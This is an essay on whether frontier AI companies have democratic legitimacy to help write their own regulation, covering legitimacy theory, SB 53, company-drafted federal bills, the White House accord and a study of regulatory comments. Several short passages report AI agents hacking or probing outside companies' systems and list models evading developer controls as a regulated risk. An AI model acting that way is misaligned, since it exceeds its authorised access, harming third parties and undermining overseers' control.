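# Do AI companies have the democratic legitimacy to help shape their own regulation?

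## What would it mean for a company to have democratic legitimacy?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known, and Meta and several Chinese firms compete with them. Governments have begun to write rules for the severe risks these models may bring, such as help with building biological weapons, and the developers help shape those rules. They lobby legislators, supply technical evidence, and in some places write the safety plans that the law then requires them to follow. Whether they have any right to this role is a question of democratic legitimacy, the standard political theorists use to judge whether those who hold power in a self-governing society hold it rightfully. Theorists developed that standard for states, so it needs some adjustment before it can be applied to companies.

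### Power and the right to use it

In a November 2025 interview on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Anderson Cooper that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making the decisions about AI. He gave this as a reason for wanting regulation. Cooper then asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. Amodei answered, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*).

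The two companies do have power. Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their models for safety, so the companies were largely left to police themselves, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. Amodei listed the sources of this power in a January 2026 essay, quoted at length in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026): large data centers, the training of frontier models, the greatest expertise in using them, and in some cases daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users. He names AI companies themselves as a tier of risk, right after his passage on authoritarian governments.

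Everything on that list concerns what a company is able to do, not why it should be the one to do it. Philosophers describe this difference using the terms *de facto* authority and legitimate authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) sets out the widely held view that a body has *de facto* authority when it claims a right to rule and enough people go along with the claim, but has legitimate authority only if it actually holds that right.

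*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) argues that technology companies already govern in some respects, because they enforce copyright and speech laws on behalf of states and set their own rules where states have failed to act. Customers' freedom to leave if they dislike the terms is a reason to think a company doesn't rule anyone, but it doesn't protect people who aren't customers, such as someone who falls ill from a pathogen that a stranger made with a model's help. And once a company's preferences become law, people subject to that law can't avoid them by choosing another company. Influence over the law therefore needs a better justification than control over one's own product.

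### Having the right and seeming to have it

Arguments about AI companies often mix two senses of legitimacy. *Normative legitimacy* means having the right to exercise a power or hold a role, whether or not people accept it. *Perceived legitimacy* means being accepted by the public as having that right, which surveys can measure. The second sense goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, who considered a regime legitimate if its participants believed in it.

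*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) applies the perceived sense of legitimacy to AI by comparing AI with social media. Platforms gave far more people a chance to speak and organize, but the public still came to question why a handful of firms should set the conditions of online visibility. Abiri expects the same to happen with AI. Even if a system behaved perfectly well, there could be a political crisis over who had chosen its objectives. Some social media platforms responded to the public's doubts by imitating public institutions. Meta, for example, set up an Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about users' posts and publishes reasoned opinions, as a court does. Abiri thinks such procedures can justify how a company uses its power but leave open why the company should have it.

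An institution can have legitimacy in one of these senses without the other. A developer with a likeable chatbot and a large advertising budget might win broad public trust without acquiring any right to write law, and a regulator acting within its mandate might be very unpopular. A poll therefore cannot settle whether companies may rightfully shape their own regulation. Polls still matter, partly because people cooperate more readily with an authority they recognize, and partly because of the political theorist David Beetham's objection to Weber, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites. Beetham held that power must be justifiable in terms of the beliefs of the people under it, so their belief that it is legitimate is not enough. If most people have heard the companies' reasons and still find them poor, that is some evidence against the companies' legitimacy even in the normative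 sense.

### Who decides, how, and with what result

Political scientists also divide democratic legitimacy by its source. In *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, Scharpf (2003) distinguished *input legitimacy*, which comes from government responding to the preferences of the governed, chiefly through elections, from *output legitimacy*, which comes from policies that solve their common problems. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Schmidt added *throughput legitimacy*, which comes from how openly and fairly the governing process runs. Schmidt judges this by the process's efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to consultation.

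A law might require every frontier developer to publish and follow a safety framework, which is a plan for testing its models for severe risks and responding to the results. California enacted a law of this kind in 2025. The input legitimacy of such a law depends on whether voters chose the legislators who passed it, whether those legislators were responding to what the public wanted, and whether voters can remove them if they were not. Its output legitimacy depends on whether the frameworks make a catastrophe less likely and whether the public would accept the law's drawbacks.

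To assess throughput, one would want to know who took part when legislators decided which companies the law should cover, whether the companies' comments on the draft became public, and whether safety researchers, unions and smaller firms had comparable access. Schmidt distinguishes interest groups that press elected representatives from outside, by letters or protests, which belong to the input side, from groups that officials regularly consult when making policy, which belong to throughput. When officials consult groups in this way, the balance of access between business and everyone else affects the legitimacy of the process itself.

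The three kinds of legitimacy can't freely replace one another. In *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, Schmidt and Wood (2019) observe that scholars often assume good results can offset limited participation, or the reverse. Scharpf denies that strength in one dimension can fully make up for weakness in another. Schmidt and Wood find that good throughput, or procedure, can't make up for a policy's failure or for a lack of citizen participation, but bad procedure casts doubt on both the participation and the results. If developers were found to have secretly picked the thresholds in the safety-framework law, an honest vote in the legislature and a good safety record afterwards would not fully remove the suspicion.

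Scharpf's account also shows that an unelected body can hold rightful power if elected ones have given it the power, limited it, and kept the ability to take it back, so Amodei's "no one" does not settle the matter. Nobody elects central bankers, for example, and they make decisions that cost people their jobs, but they act under a mandate. Legislation sets the purposes that an independent agency must pursue and the means it may use, and elected politicians can generally reverse its choices or end its independence by ordinary legislation. A developer might in principle receive a mandate too. An important difference from a central bank is that a developer has shareholders or investors who gain or lose by the rules it writes.

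### A right to speak and a claim to be heeded

Companies don't need a mandate to express an opinion. In the United States, the First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, and courts extend that protection to corporations. This legal right prevents the government from interfering with the speaker, but it doesn't require legislators to agree with a petition or even read it. A moral claim to be heeded would be stronger. If a company had one, a legislator would be wrong to give its view no weight.

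A dispute from November 2025 illustrates this difference. Anthropic announced that it had thwarted what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out by AI without substantial human intervention. When Chris Murphy, a senator from Connecticut, voiced concern, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning that an industry uses its influence to bend regulation in its favor. According to Rogelberg, LeCun suspected that the purpose was to regulate open-source models out of existence. LeCun was disputing how much weight a senator should give Anthropic's warning, not Anthropic's freedom to publish it. The same scrutiny applies to LeCun, because his employer had released models for anyone to download and stood to lose from such regulation.

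Amodei relied on both ideas in early 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* records Jo Ling Kent asking him why Americans should trust the head of a private company with such decisions instead of the federal government. He replied that a private company may choose what to sell, and the government may buy from someone else. Any seller has this liberty, and it requires no special wisdom. He also said that Anthropic is a good judge of what its models can do reliably, and that it can see where the law hasn't kept up with the technology. This second argument is a claim to be heeded, and it depends on the evidence that Anthropic's judgment is good.

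Amodei also conceded that the decision belongs to Congress in the long run, and defended the company's limits as a stopgap while Congress catches up. Kent pointed out that if AI keeps advancing at its present pace, Congress may never catch up. Amodei answered that only a few issues are at stake and that Congress has to catch up only once. That may be right about surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it is a weak general defense of companies standing in for legislatures. New capabilities will keep raising new issues, and a stopgap with no end date or condition for ending is hard to tell from a permanent arrangement. In any case, the freedom to withhold a product does not entitle a company to write the law that eventually governs it.

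### Five roles

"Helping to shape regulation" covers activities that differ greatly in how much they require of the public. The table separates five roles a company can have, again using the safety-framework law as the example.

| Role | What the company does | Who can still correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Petitioner | Asks legislators to pass, change or reject the bill | Legislators, who may simply refuse |
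| Source of evidence | Supplies test results, incident reports and cost estimates | Legislators, if they can check the facts |
| Co-drafter | Proposes wording for the bill or for the standards under it | Legislators or officials, working from the company's text |
| Rule-maker | Writes the framework that the law makes binding | A regulator, if the law lets one reject the framework |
| Judge of its own compliance | Decides whether it has kept to the framework | An outsider, if the law lets one reopen the finding |

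Scharpf argues that the more a policy threatens people's important interests, the stronger the arguments for it must be. By the same reasoning, a company needs a stronger justification for each role further down the table, because it decides more of the outcome and other people have fewer chances to notice and undo a mistake, while its financial interest stays the same. This ranking holds only for rules of similar importance. Letting a company certify that it filed a form on time, for example, needs less justification than letting it draft the clause on liability for a catastrophe. Whether AI companies have the legitimacy to help shape their own regulation therefore depends on the role, and a company could qualify for some of the five roles but not others.

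Petitioning needs the least justification, because the legislator remains free to say no. Companies petition both for and against preemption, the overriding of US state laws by federal law. Amodei, for example, wrote in June 2025 against a proposed ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. But a legislator is less free to refuse when they expect a super PAC to spend millions on the next race. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Some critics argue, on grounds of political equality, that corporations should not even have the same standing to petition as citizens.

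A company that supplies evidence has to show more than one that only makes requests, because evidence changes what officials believe. A legislator can turn down a request without knowing anything about AI, but cannot easily discount a test result that only the company could produce. The company must therefore be candid about unfavorable findings as well as favorable ones, and officials need a way to check what it reports.

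Providing accurate evidence does not by itself entitle a company to help draft a rule. A rule's thresholds, exemptions and deadlines determine how much risk the public bears, and a company can know how its model behaves without knowing how much risk that should be. Officials can rewrite a company's draft, but a short-staffed office may leave most of it unchanged. A company that helps draft a rule therefore has to explain why it should have this access when others with a stake in the rule do not, or share the access with them.

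When a company makes rules, it exercises authority rather than just influence. *Non-State Actors and the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Furendal, points out that much of the global governance of AI already consists of "soft law", meaning norms without binding legal force, and that non-state actors write or help to write a large share of it. Soft law may aim at effects similar to those of binding regulation. But according to *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), democratic legitimacy may depend heavily on what kind of body adopts a rule and where that body got its authority. *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, by Erman and Furendal, applies this idea to technology companies. It grants that they may strengthen accountability and transparency, but concludes that they currently lack the right kind of authority to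 make global AI governance democratic. At the national level, the natural remedy is co-regulation, in which companies write or run part of the rules under a public authority that can reject or enforce them. That would give a developer something like the central bank's mandate, provided that the public authority has the staff and the will to use its powers.

A company needs the strongest justification for judging its own compliance, because this role can cancel the safeguards on every other role. Suppose legislators weighed the evidence well, the drafting was open, and a regulator approved the framework. If the company alone then decides whether it ran the tests it promised, and whether the results were bad enough to delay a release, the public has only the company's word that it is following the rule. An adverse finding would cost the company money, perhaps just as a rival is about to release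 a competing model. Legal systems have long refused to let people judge their own cases, however honest they may be, and a developer that asks for an exception has to show what would expose a false finding.

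## Where do AI companies already have a hand in the rules?

AI companies already hold each of the five roles somewhere, from asking for laws to judging whether they have kept their own promises. Who can overrule them varies widely. In California, a court can overrule them on some points only, while nobody outside the company can do so under the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

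### Safety frameworks in California and Europe

California's safety-framework law, SB 53, has frontier developers write some of the rules they must follow. A large developer has to write, publish and follow a safety framework. It must also report safety incidents within 15 days, share internal risk assessments with the state in confidence, and protect whistleblowers, as The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* explained shortly before the bill passed. The law lists the topics a framework must cover, such as how the developer tests for catastrophic risks, but leaves the content to the developer, and no official has to approve it. The state's attorney general can seek fines from a developer that breaks its own framework, but can't challenge a framework for being too weak. A developer that promises little therefore faces less risk of a fine than one that promises a lot. Only the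 legislature can correct this, by changing the law.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 while it was still a bill. Legislators could have ignored the endorsement, but Anthropic was supporting a law under which it would write part of the rules itself.

The European Union gives outsiders more control. Its AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice spells out how to meet them. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission's AI Office wrote the code in 2024 and 2025. Companies, academics and civil society groups commented on successive drafts, and the model developers also had their own workshops with the experts. The developers therefore had better access than most other participants, though they weren't co-drafters. Signing the code gives a developer a simpler way to show that it complies with the Act. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show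 compliance by other means. Signatories still write their own safety frameworks, but they must give them to the AI Office, and the Commission can order a developer to do more.

The EU relies on technical standards for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Committees of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write these standards. Companies are full co-drafters, and they are well placed to influence the result because they can afford to send staff to years of meetings. The Commission can overrule the committees by declining to recognize a standard or by issuing its own specifications.

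### Bills that companies wrote

On June 2, 2026, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a plan for a federal law. The company wants Congress to turn the common core of the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois into national law, then preempt state laws on the same risks. Developers would publish safety frameworks, hire an outside auditor every year, report serious incidents and remain liable for severe harms. The most capable models would also have to undergo an evaluation before release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department.

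OpenAI would let CAISI recommend safeguards, but the center's job would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would then have to disclose what CAISI found and how it responded. If CAISI missed its deadline for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty, so a poorly funded CAISI could not even delay a release.

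OpenAI uses "democratic" to mean that representative government, "not private companies acting alone", makes the rules, and that companies disclose enough for the public to hold them to account. It also says that no single lab should decide the pace of AI innovation. But that pace depends heavily on decisions to release particular models, which the plan leaves to each lab. Congress may delegate such decisions, but each lab, unlike a central bank, has investors who stand to gain or lose money from what it decides.

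Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviewed each provision of the plan in a commentary also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). Khan worries most that SB 53 would be gone before anything replaced it. Congress could preempt state law in a day, but the evaluation methods, definitions and certified auditors that the federal system needs would take years to build. OpenAI never defines "severe risk", for example, although the duties to evaluate models, the protection of whistleblowers and the liability for harm all depend on the term. There is also no agreed way to measure how far AI has begun to speed up its own development, which OpenAI considers a central danger.

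Fatima Khan also points out how much the transparency provisions would leave to the developer, which would write the framework, report on it and choose what to redact from both documents. The yearly audit would not correct this, because the auditor would check whether the company had followed its framework, not whether the report was complete. Khan proposes filing an unredacted copy with a regulator and having someone other than the company settle disputes over redactions. She finds OpenAI's narrow idea of safety both defensible and convenient. It covers catastrophes but omits fraud, discrimination and privacy, which account for most of an AI business's everyday compliance costs.

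OpenAI's plan has no legal force, so Congress can reject any part of it. But Fatima Khan warns that legislators who merely ratify a company's proposal would not be governing democratically, and that they need the capacity to develop policy themselves. Such ratification is the main risk when a company helps draft the rules. OpenAI worked out preemption, which it wants, in far more detail than the measurements and institutions that would have to come first, and a busy legislator could easily adopt preemption and postpone the rest.

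Eight days after OpenAI, Anthropic asked for a stronger regulator. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared frontier models to airplanes and proposed rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would test the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if it found the risks unacceptable.

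The draft bill that Anthropic brought to Congress in the autumn would give the government much less discretion. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* summarizes an October 16 report by Politico, which obtained a copy. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls. Automated research, the fourth risk in Amodei's essay, is not on Politico's list. Only the Commerce Department could seek to suspend a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the bill would also override state rules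 on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

The casualty and damage figures resemble those in SB 53, which uses them to define the catastrophic risks that a framework has to address. Anthropic's bill instead uses them as the minimum danger that would justify stopping a model. It is reasonable to make companies plan for disasters of that size, but much less obvious that the government should have to wait until one is imminent before stopping a model.

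Several specialists read the leaked text within days, and Zvi Mowshowitz collected their reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier labs had offered. But he thought it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, because the leaked bill gives regulators almost no power to make new rules and less power to shut down a model in an emergency. He was also surprised that auditors would not need a license. Since labs would choose and pay their auditors, auditors might compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit.

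Nathan Calvin, an AI policy lawyer, argued that the bill would leave people less protected than existing law does. As he reads it, state courts would lose their general power to halt dangerous AI development. The remaining federal power would be hard to use, because an official would have to show that nothing short of suspension could prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would have to weigh the harm to the developer. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's safety law, thinks the bill fails to meet the standard in Anthropic's own June framework, which said Congress should preempt state law only with a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures.

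Anthropic's spokesperson said that the bill represents the June proposals, according to CNA. Bores seems to be right about the power to block a release. A government that can stop "unacceptable" risks has much more power than one that must prove an imminent catastrophe to a judge.

### Audits and the White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the heads of several leading companies met President Donald Trump and signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) names Sam Altman for OpenAI instead.

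In the one-page accord, each company agrees to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, hire an independent external auditor, and have a committee of independent directors receive the reports and make sure problems are fixed. The companies will also meet to "establish standards and best practices", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The signatories acknowledge that it may make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops.

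Trump called the accord "morally binding". It contains no penalties, and as NDTV Profit notes, it doesn't settle who picks the auditors or what standards they apply. So the companies both write the rules and judge their own compliance. The last person who can overrule management is a director of the same company. Zuckerberg called the accord a significant positive step that should give people more confidence in the technology. The L.A. Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* quotes Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, who described it as an agreement not to be regulated and not to give the public a voice.

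The accord may still have had some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November OpenAI gave four outside organizations access to its internal systems and said this supported its commitments under the accord. But California had sued OpenAI the same week. The state's attorney general cited 80 incidents as signs of a "loss of control", including one in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company, so the accord was at most one of several pressures. A similar pledge followed in Paris, where ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, joined six governments in promising independent tests and shutdowns of systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that it is unclear how anyone would enforce these promises. The US government, Google and Meta had not signed.

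Companies have also proposed how a future law should organize audits. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy statements of five developers. The table draws on that comparison, OpenAI's plan and the reports about Anthropic's bill.

| Company | Who would check the developer | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Registered evaluators, whom the developer may pay | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
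| OpenAI | CAISI before release, and a private auditor every year | Only the developer |
| Google | Established audit firms, under an industry-funded body that the government supervises | No agency at its own discretion; the developer certifies its own model |
| Microsoft (2023) | Outside testers, as part of a licensing system | A new regulator, by refusing a license |
| Meta | The government, using partly trained models and staff that companies supply | Only the developer |

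The auditors Google proposes would at first mainly check whether a company had followed its own stated process. Fatima Khan found the same limit in OpenAI's plan. Such an audit can show that a company broke its promises, but not that the promises were inadequate, so who writes the audit standards matters more than who performs the audit. OpenAI would have CAISI write the standards, developing its methods with AI developers and others. The L.A. Times columnist Michael Hiltzik fears that the industry would control CAISI, because nearly every AI company belongs to a standards consortium run by CAISI's parent agency. Membership alone is weak evidence of control, especially as universities belong too. Still, a small agency that relies on developers for access and technical methods would find it hard to set a standard that they all opposed.

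### A review whose rules the public can't read

In one part of US policy, the government can overrule a company. On June 2, 2026, Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers let the government examine their most capable models before release. The final order allows 30 days for this, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to Lawfare, a legal affairs publication. The head of the National Security Agency determines which models qualify, and the tests behind that decision may be classified. *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) criticized the order for avoiding the usual process for making rules and holding officials to account.

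In early August officials presented the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the administration did not plan to publish the framework and that, according to a source, only a handful of companies were in the room when officials explained it. The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and makers of these models worry that customers will prefer products that seem to have government approval. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article.

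A license is permission that a company must have before it may act, and the June order explicitly states that it does not create one. Adam Conner argues in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that companies now need permission in practice. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what foreigners may obtain from the United States, against Anthropic's two most advanced models. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said that the government had requested this. In July, according to Axios, the administration approved a broad launch. Conner concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that a company that has watched a rival lose its products will treat the next request as an order. He infers this motive, since OpenAI presented its decision as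 cooperation, but OpenAI could hardly have overlooked what had just happened to Anthropic.

The Commerce Department gave Anthropic as little as ninety minutes to cut off access to its models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the department lifted the controls nineteen days later, after Anthropic privately agreed to look for security risks, coordinate on future models and report malicious activity. Other developers could not tell from this how to avoid the same treatment.

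Under the framework, the companies supply evidence when they hand over their models, but outsiders can't tell whether they also influenced the text, because neither the text nor the discussions are public. This secrecy is a failure of throughput legitimacy, whatever the framework contains. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favors stricter rules, wrote in a post that Nolan quotes, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." An elected president's power to overrule the companies isn't enough to fix this, because Congress never explicitly granted that power, and voters can't judge how he uses it if they don't know the criteria.

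### Objections to company-designed rules

Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission from 2021 to 2025, attacked industry self-regulation in an op-ed published soon after the accord. Her main evidence is Meta, which began to set up forms of self-governance around 2018. She thinks these served mainly to hold off the government, and notes that jury trials later revealed that Meta had concealed evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers. She also rejects the idea that AI companies operate in a legal vacuum that they must help to fill. Product liability, negligence and consumer protection law already apply to them, and state and federal enforcers could use these laws now. For new legislation, she suggests mandatory testing, truly independent supervision and breaking up the largest firms.

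Lina Khan writes that Amodei has proposed letting the companies police themselves. This describes the accord he signed quite well, but it is unfair to his June essay, which calls for binding law. Her point about existing law is harder to answer, and it weakens any argument that the public must accept the companies' terms or have no protection. But lawsuits mostly come after the harm, which would be too late for the catastrophes the companies describe. Khan's own call for mandatory testing suggests she sees this limit too.

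The journalist Brian Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, calls Anthropic's bill regulatory capture, because the company would set terms that require very little of it while weakening the political will for anything stronger. His claim that the bill would let models kill dozens of people without penalty is overstated. The bill's threshold of $1 billion in damage or 50 casualties determines when the government may stop a model, and Merchant only presumes that the company would also escape liability afterwards. He has a stronger argument about the summer of 2026, when AI agents from several companies hacked or probed outside systems. As far as anyone has reported, none of those incidents came near the threshold, so the government could not have used the bill to intervene.

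The companies can best defend their role by pointing out that they are asking for binding law when they could have asked to be left alone. Amodei says Anthropic at first supported only transparency rules because, in 2023 and 2024, nobody knew what form the risks would take, and a detailed law might have created useless paperwork while missing the real danger. Now that the risks are visible, he wants the government to act on them. Someone has to write a first draft, which legislators can then change or discard. Even Fatima Khan, despite her criticism, credits OpenAI with one of the first comprehensive plans from any frontier developer.

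Anthropic can also defend the part of its bill that looks most self-serving, the requirement for a judge's order. The government had shut down Anthropic's models that June on criteria that nobody outside could examine. In the reactions Mowshowitz collected, Bullock grants that a person who takes safety seriously might still limit emergency powers if they distrusted the president who would hold them. Conner, who does not want to leave frontier models unregulated, also wants judicial review. This is a good argument for involving a court, but it does not support the high threshold or the removal of state rules, because neither is necessary to protect a company from political retaliation.

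Congress has so far shown that it can refuse AI companies' requests. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on November 19 Representative Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's two sponsors, published an outline of changes that would let stronger state laws survive. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had asked for the opposite. The Democrats, who have promised more oversight of AI companies, take control of both chambers in January 2027. In early December the accord was still voluntary, and AP expected Trump to resist anything that might hinder the industry. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new majorities at 259 seats or more in the House and 56 in the Senate, short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

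## Does expert knowledge entitle companies to a part in rule-making?

The usual reason for giving AI companies a role in writing the rules is that they know the most about the technology. Amodei relied on it when he called Anthropic a good judge of what its models can do reliably. Set out in steps, the argument looks like this:

1. Good rules for frontier AI require detailed knowledge of the systems and of how developers build them.
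2. The developers hold most of that knowledge.
3. Those who hold the knowledge that good rules require should take part in making the rules.
4. Therefore, the developers should take part in making the rules.

California's first attempt at an AI safety law shows why rule-making requires technical knowledge. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That same month OpenAI released o1, a model that improves its answers by reasoning for longer. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that a much smaller version, o1-mini, could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet would almost certainly have escaped the law. The paper also lists questions that legislators would have to answer before anyone could measure training computation, such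 as whether to count failed training runs.

Developers do have an advantage in expert knowledge, and Ball and Ramakrishnan point to the government's lack of technical expertise. But outsiders can learn a good deal if a company gives them access, as OpenAI did with four organizations in November 2026. Developers' expertise also gives them no advantage in judging how much risk the public should bear.

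The argument from expertise supports some of the five roles but not others. A petitioner needs no expertise. The need for knowledge is a reason to hear evidence from anyone who has it, including academics and independent testers. Developers' greater knowledge is a reason to hear from them in particular, and to ask for their help with wording that could fail for technical reasons, as the 10²⁶ threshold did. It can also support letting a company write its own rules on details that differ between companies or change faster than officials can follow. It doesn't support letting a company judge its own compliance. The company knows most about that too, but outsiders need that knowledge to check the company.

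The argument that knowledgeable people should "take part" in rule-making is difficult mainly because taking part could mean testifying or deciding. As it stands, the argument only justifies testifying, and it might even justify a duty to testify instead of a right. If the public needs facts that only developers have, a legislature can order the developers to disclose them. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main task of frontier AI regulation, at least for now, is to help policymakers and the public understand the risks.

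### What companies tell regulators

If companies deserve a role for their knowledge, one would expect them to give regulators a lot of evidence. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested this using public comments. When a US federal agency proposes a rule, anyone may comment in writing, and the agency must consider the comments before issuing the final rule. Agencies also invite comments when only gathering information. The researchers selected 40 such proceedings on AI, run by ten agencies, that had led to a government response such as guidance or a report. They discarded comments under two pages and duplicates from mass campaigns, which left 2,664 of 13,698 comments.

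The researchers then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked its output against comments they had annotated by hand. They sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. They compared types of commenter using statistical models that adjusted for comment length and for organizations that commented repeatedly.

For comments of equal length, businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except individuals. Universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which mostly cited websites. Trade associations, which often speak for businesses, cited legal sources about three times as often as businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies may leave legal arguments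 to their associations, so looking at companies alone understates what industry as a whole submits.

The researchers found no reliable difference between how often businesses and others cited their own work. They had expected businesses to do so more, as food companies did in an earlier study of public health consultations. Thirty-eight organizations accounted for 55% of all self-citations, and only ten of them were businesses. But when businesses cited their own research, 64% of those citations were to papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 39% for universities.

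Tran and colleagues classify businesses as "issue advocates" and civil society groups as "honest brokers," terms they borrow from the political scientist Roger Pielke. An issue advocate offers evidence that narrows the choice to a favored policy, while an honest broker offers evidence that keeps several options open. The data can't fully support these labels, because the researchers did not examine how commenters used their sources, and a comment with fifty citations may be as one-sided as one with five.

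The study may also miss knowledge that only companies have, because a company that describes its own unpublished test results might cite nothing. And many of the businesses in the sample don't develop frontier models. So although the study gives little reason to think that regulators depend on companies for published evidence, they may still depend on them for private evidence.

### Knowing better and being in charge

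The philosopher David Estlund would say that even if developers know best what the rules should be, this gives them no right to make the rules. In *Democratic Authority* (2007), he grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at recognizing them. But he asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to conclude that people who know better should therefore be in charge.

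Estlund considers medicine as a counterexample, since most people would rather follow a doctor than vote on their treatment. But the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, and even a brilliant surgeon would be wrong to operate without it. Most people have never consented to their government in this way, so political authority needs another basis. Estlund thinks its justification must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, even mistaken ones. If the pope knew God's will, for example, atheists could still reasonably reject a law that had no other justification. Estlund excludes views he considers disqualified, such as the belief that one race may rule another.

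According to the review article *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), Estlund rejects the argument for rule by experts because it assumes that knowing the answers to political questions entitles people to rule. Many democrats instead deny that these questions have true answers, or that only a few people know them, but Estlund finds neither reply conclusive. The argument for giving AI companies a part in rule-making has the same weakness, because one can accept everything the developers say about their knowledge and still ask why they should decide.

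The economist Bryan Caplan objected to Estlund in an online debate at Cato Unbound. In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), he writes that "because I know best" seems a much better answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspects that Estlund's test of acceptability comes close to assuming that democracy is right. Caplan is right that numbers alone are a poor justification. Estlund partly agrees, since he points out that flipping a coin would be just as fair as voting and much cheaper. In his view, democratic laws bind people partly because democratic procedures tend to produce better decisions than chance. He compares these laws to jury verdicts, which people should respect even when the jury is wrong.

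Replying to Caplan in Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund argues that reasonable citizens could doubt that economists know best, even if economists do. Citizens have stronger grounds to doubt AI companies, which stand to gain or lose money depending on the rules. Experts at rival companies also disagree, as when LeCun dismissed Anthropic's warning about an AI cyberattack. Still, Estlund's theory supports giving developers a serious hearing, though not a vote. If laws owe part of their authority to a procedure that tends to get things right, legislators who refuse to hear the people who built the systems weaken their own claim to be obeyed.

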